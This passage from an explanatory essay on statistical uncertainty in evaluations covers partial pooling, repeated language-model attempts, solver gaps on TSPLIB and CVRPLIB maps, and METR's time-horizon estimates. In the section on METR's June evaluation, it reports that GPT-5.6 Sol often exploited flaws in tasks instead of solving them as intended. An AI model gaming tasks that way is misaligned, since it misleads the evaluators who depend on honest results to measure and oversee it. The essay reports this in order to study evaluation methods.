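Here s is the bucket's sampling error, and τ is how much true accuracies typically differ from the curve. Suppose the curve predicts 85%, the measured accuracy in the bucket is 60%, and τ is 10 points. With 5 instances, s is about 16 points and w is 0.28, so the estimate is 78%. With 100 instances, w is 0.89 and the estimate is 63%. Luck alone therefore can't move the estimate far from the curve when the bucket is small.

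Partial pooling can also hide a real drop in accuracy. If all five large instances fail, the same calculation gives 61%, although the raw result all but rules out an accuracy that high. Partial pooling works well when accuracy varies between sizes in small, irregular ways, and badly when it drops sharply beyond some size. A researcher who suspects such a drop should let the accuracy curve jump at the training maximum before pooling. In any case, the raw counts should appear next to the estimate, because a reader can't tell from 61% alone that every large instance failed.

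### Instances, attempts and training runs

The intervals so far show how one trained model's score might change with other test instances. They don't show how the score might change if someone trained the model again. When training runs on addition split into successful and failed clusters, a test on 64,000 sums measures each run's accuracy almost perfectly but doesn't show which cluster the next run will fall into.

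Fifty runs on the same five instances can't show how well the method does on a sixth. Supporting a claim about one released model takes many instances, and supporting a claim about a training method takes many runs as well.

Language models add another kind of variation, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Miller separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers, and works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. For a test of five questions, that case gives these standard errors:

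| Attempts per question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points |
| 6 | 15 points |
| Unlimited | 13 points |

Treating six attempts at each of five questions as 30 separate questions would give an uncertainty of 9 points, which is too low. Repeating questions helps, but after a handful of attempts at each, only new questions reduce the uncertainty much.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how strongly results can depend on the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs a model six times on each of its software tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

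### Three maps and four delivery problems

The real-world part of the ResizeCO study has very few large instances. Besides random maps, Davidovitch and colleagues used two public libraries, TSPLIB for the travelling salesman problem and CVRPLIB for delivery routes. They split each library's instances into three size groups and reported the average gap for each group. Their appendix gives totals of 24 and 22 instances, respectively, but no count per group.

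The missing counts are in the libraries. TSPLIB has 9, 12 and 3 maps with ordinary straight-line distances in the three size ranges, 24 in total. The largest group therefore has three maps, rl11849, usa13509 and brd14051, where the number in each name is the number of cities. The largest delivery group covers 7,000 to 15,000 customers. The collections the study cites have four problems in that range, one for Antwerp, two for Ghent and one for Brussels.

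| Solver | Average gap, 3 largest maps | Average gap, 4 largest delivery problems |
|---|---|---|
| ResizeCO | 5.40% | 8.64% |
| MaskCO | 7.23% | 18.37% |
| DIFUSCO | 5.14% | not tested |
| SIT | 5.89% | not tested |

The averages need no interval for the choice of instances when they only describe these seven, but they do when used to estimate performance on other maps of similar size. DIFUSCO's lead over ResizeCO is 0.26 percentage points, which is too small to rank them because a difference of 0.8 points on a single map would produce it even if the two solvers tied on the others. DIFUSCO also took 13 times as long, and the choice of maps is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

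ResizeCO leads MaskCO by an average of 1.83 points on the three maps. With three paired differences, the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus about 2.5 standard deviations of those differences, so the lead is distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation is below 0.74 points. The published averages are not enough to determine whether it is. On the four delivery problems, the average lead is 9.7 points, which is distinguishable from zero unless the standard deviation exceeds about 6 points. The delivery result is therefore more secure, but it also reflects a change in the kind of problem, since those problems have 21 to 100 customers per vehicle tour and the training problems had around 10.

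Counting wins on so few instances can't establish which solver is better. If two solvers were equally good, one or the other would win on all three maps a quarter of the time and on all four delivery problems an eighth of the time. The chance of one solver winning every instance falls below 5% only when there are at least six instances. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the wins, so it would be useful to report the gap for each of these seven problems alongside the averages.

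The 16 random maps of 10,000 cities support firmer conclusions than you might expect from so few. Random maps of that size closely resemble each other, and the gap is a fine-grained score, so each map provides far more information than one right or wrong answer. The result applies only to random maps.

### A curve through human working time

METR's *time horizons* are probably the best-known case of fitting one curve to all sizes. The size of a task is the time human experts need for it, usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written

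logit P(success) = β·(log₂ h − log₂ t),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success declines, and h is the *50% time horizon*. At t = h the right-hand side is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may need only minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so most of their sizes are estimates.

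Thirty-one tasks is still a small sample. If a model solved 18 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 41% to 74%, without accounting for uncertainty in the human times.

The next model was already close to the limit of what the collection could measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). No task in the collection takes over 30 hours, so the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest one. The interval is lopsided for the same reason that ten right out of ten leaves the true success rate uncertain. When a model succeeds on many of the hardest tasks available, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops.

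### How one-minute tasks affect a 12-hour estimate

In a note from March, METR (2026) lists other factors that could change the figures. One is that failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the logistic curve. The table shows two curves for a hypothetical model that succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks. The curves differ only in their success rate on one-minute tasks.

| Success on one-minute tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
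|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3.2 hours | 12 hours |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 21 hours |

A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve. This lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% horizon, so the model with more failures seems able to handle longer tasks. The note describes the same pattern in METR's own fits.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the shape of the curve from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better. But it can't fix the shortage of long tasks, and Fithian advises reading each horizon alongside plots of how well the curve fits.

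Correcting errors in the human times can raise or lower horizons. The March note also suggests that correcting for noise in these times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the humans' failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate is less sensitive, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, though errors in the human times for only the longest tasks would.

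### Where METR stops trusting its own curve

In its February 2026 report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. In May it added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest task is well above 16 hours, but the caution is sensible because so few tasks are that long.

Its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why. The model often exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them as intended, and METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated those runs. The trade magazine R&D World gives the figures:

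| Treatment of the disputed runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the disputed runs removed the data for several long tasks, which already had the least data. It also changes which tasks remain, just as keeping only the routing instances that an exact solver finished changes which instances remain. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

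METR's update of November 20, 2026 includes much longer tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that measuring those capabilities is also becoming harder. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A working week is longer than any task in the earlier collection, so the week-long estimate depends on the new tasks and on how well METR judged their length.

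Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also adds more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If tasks like this are common among the longest ones, length and type will change together, and either could cause a drop in performance on the longest tasks. Separating their effects would require enough short open-ended tasks and enough long tasks that a program can check.
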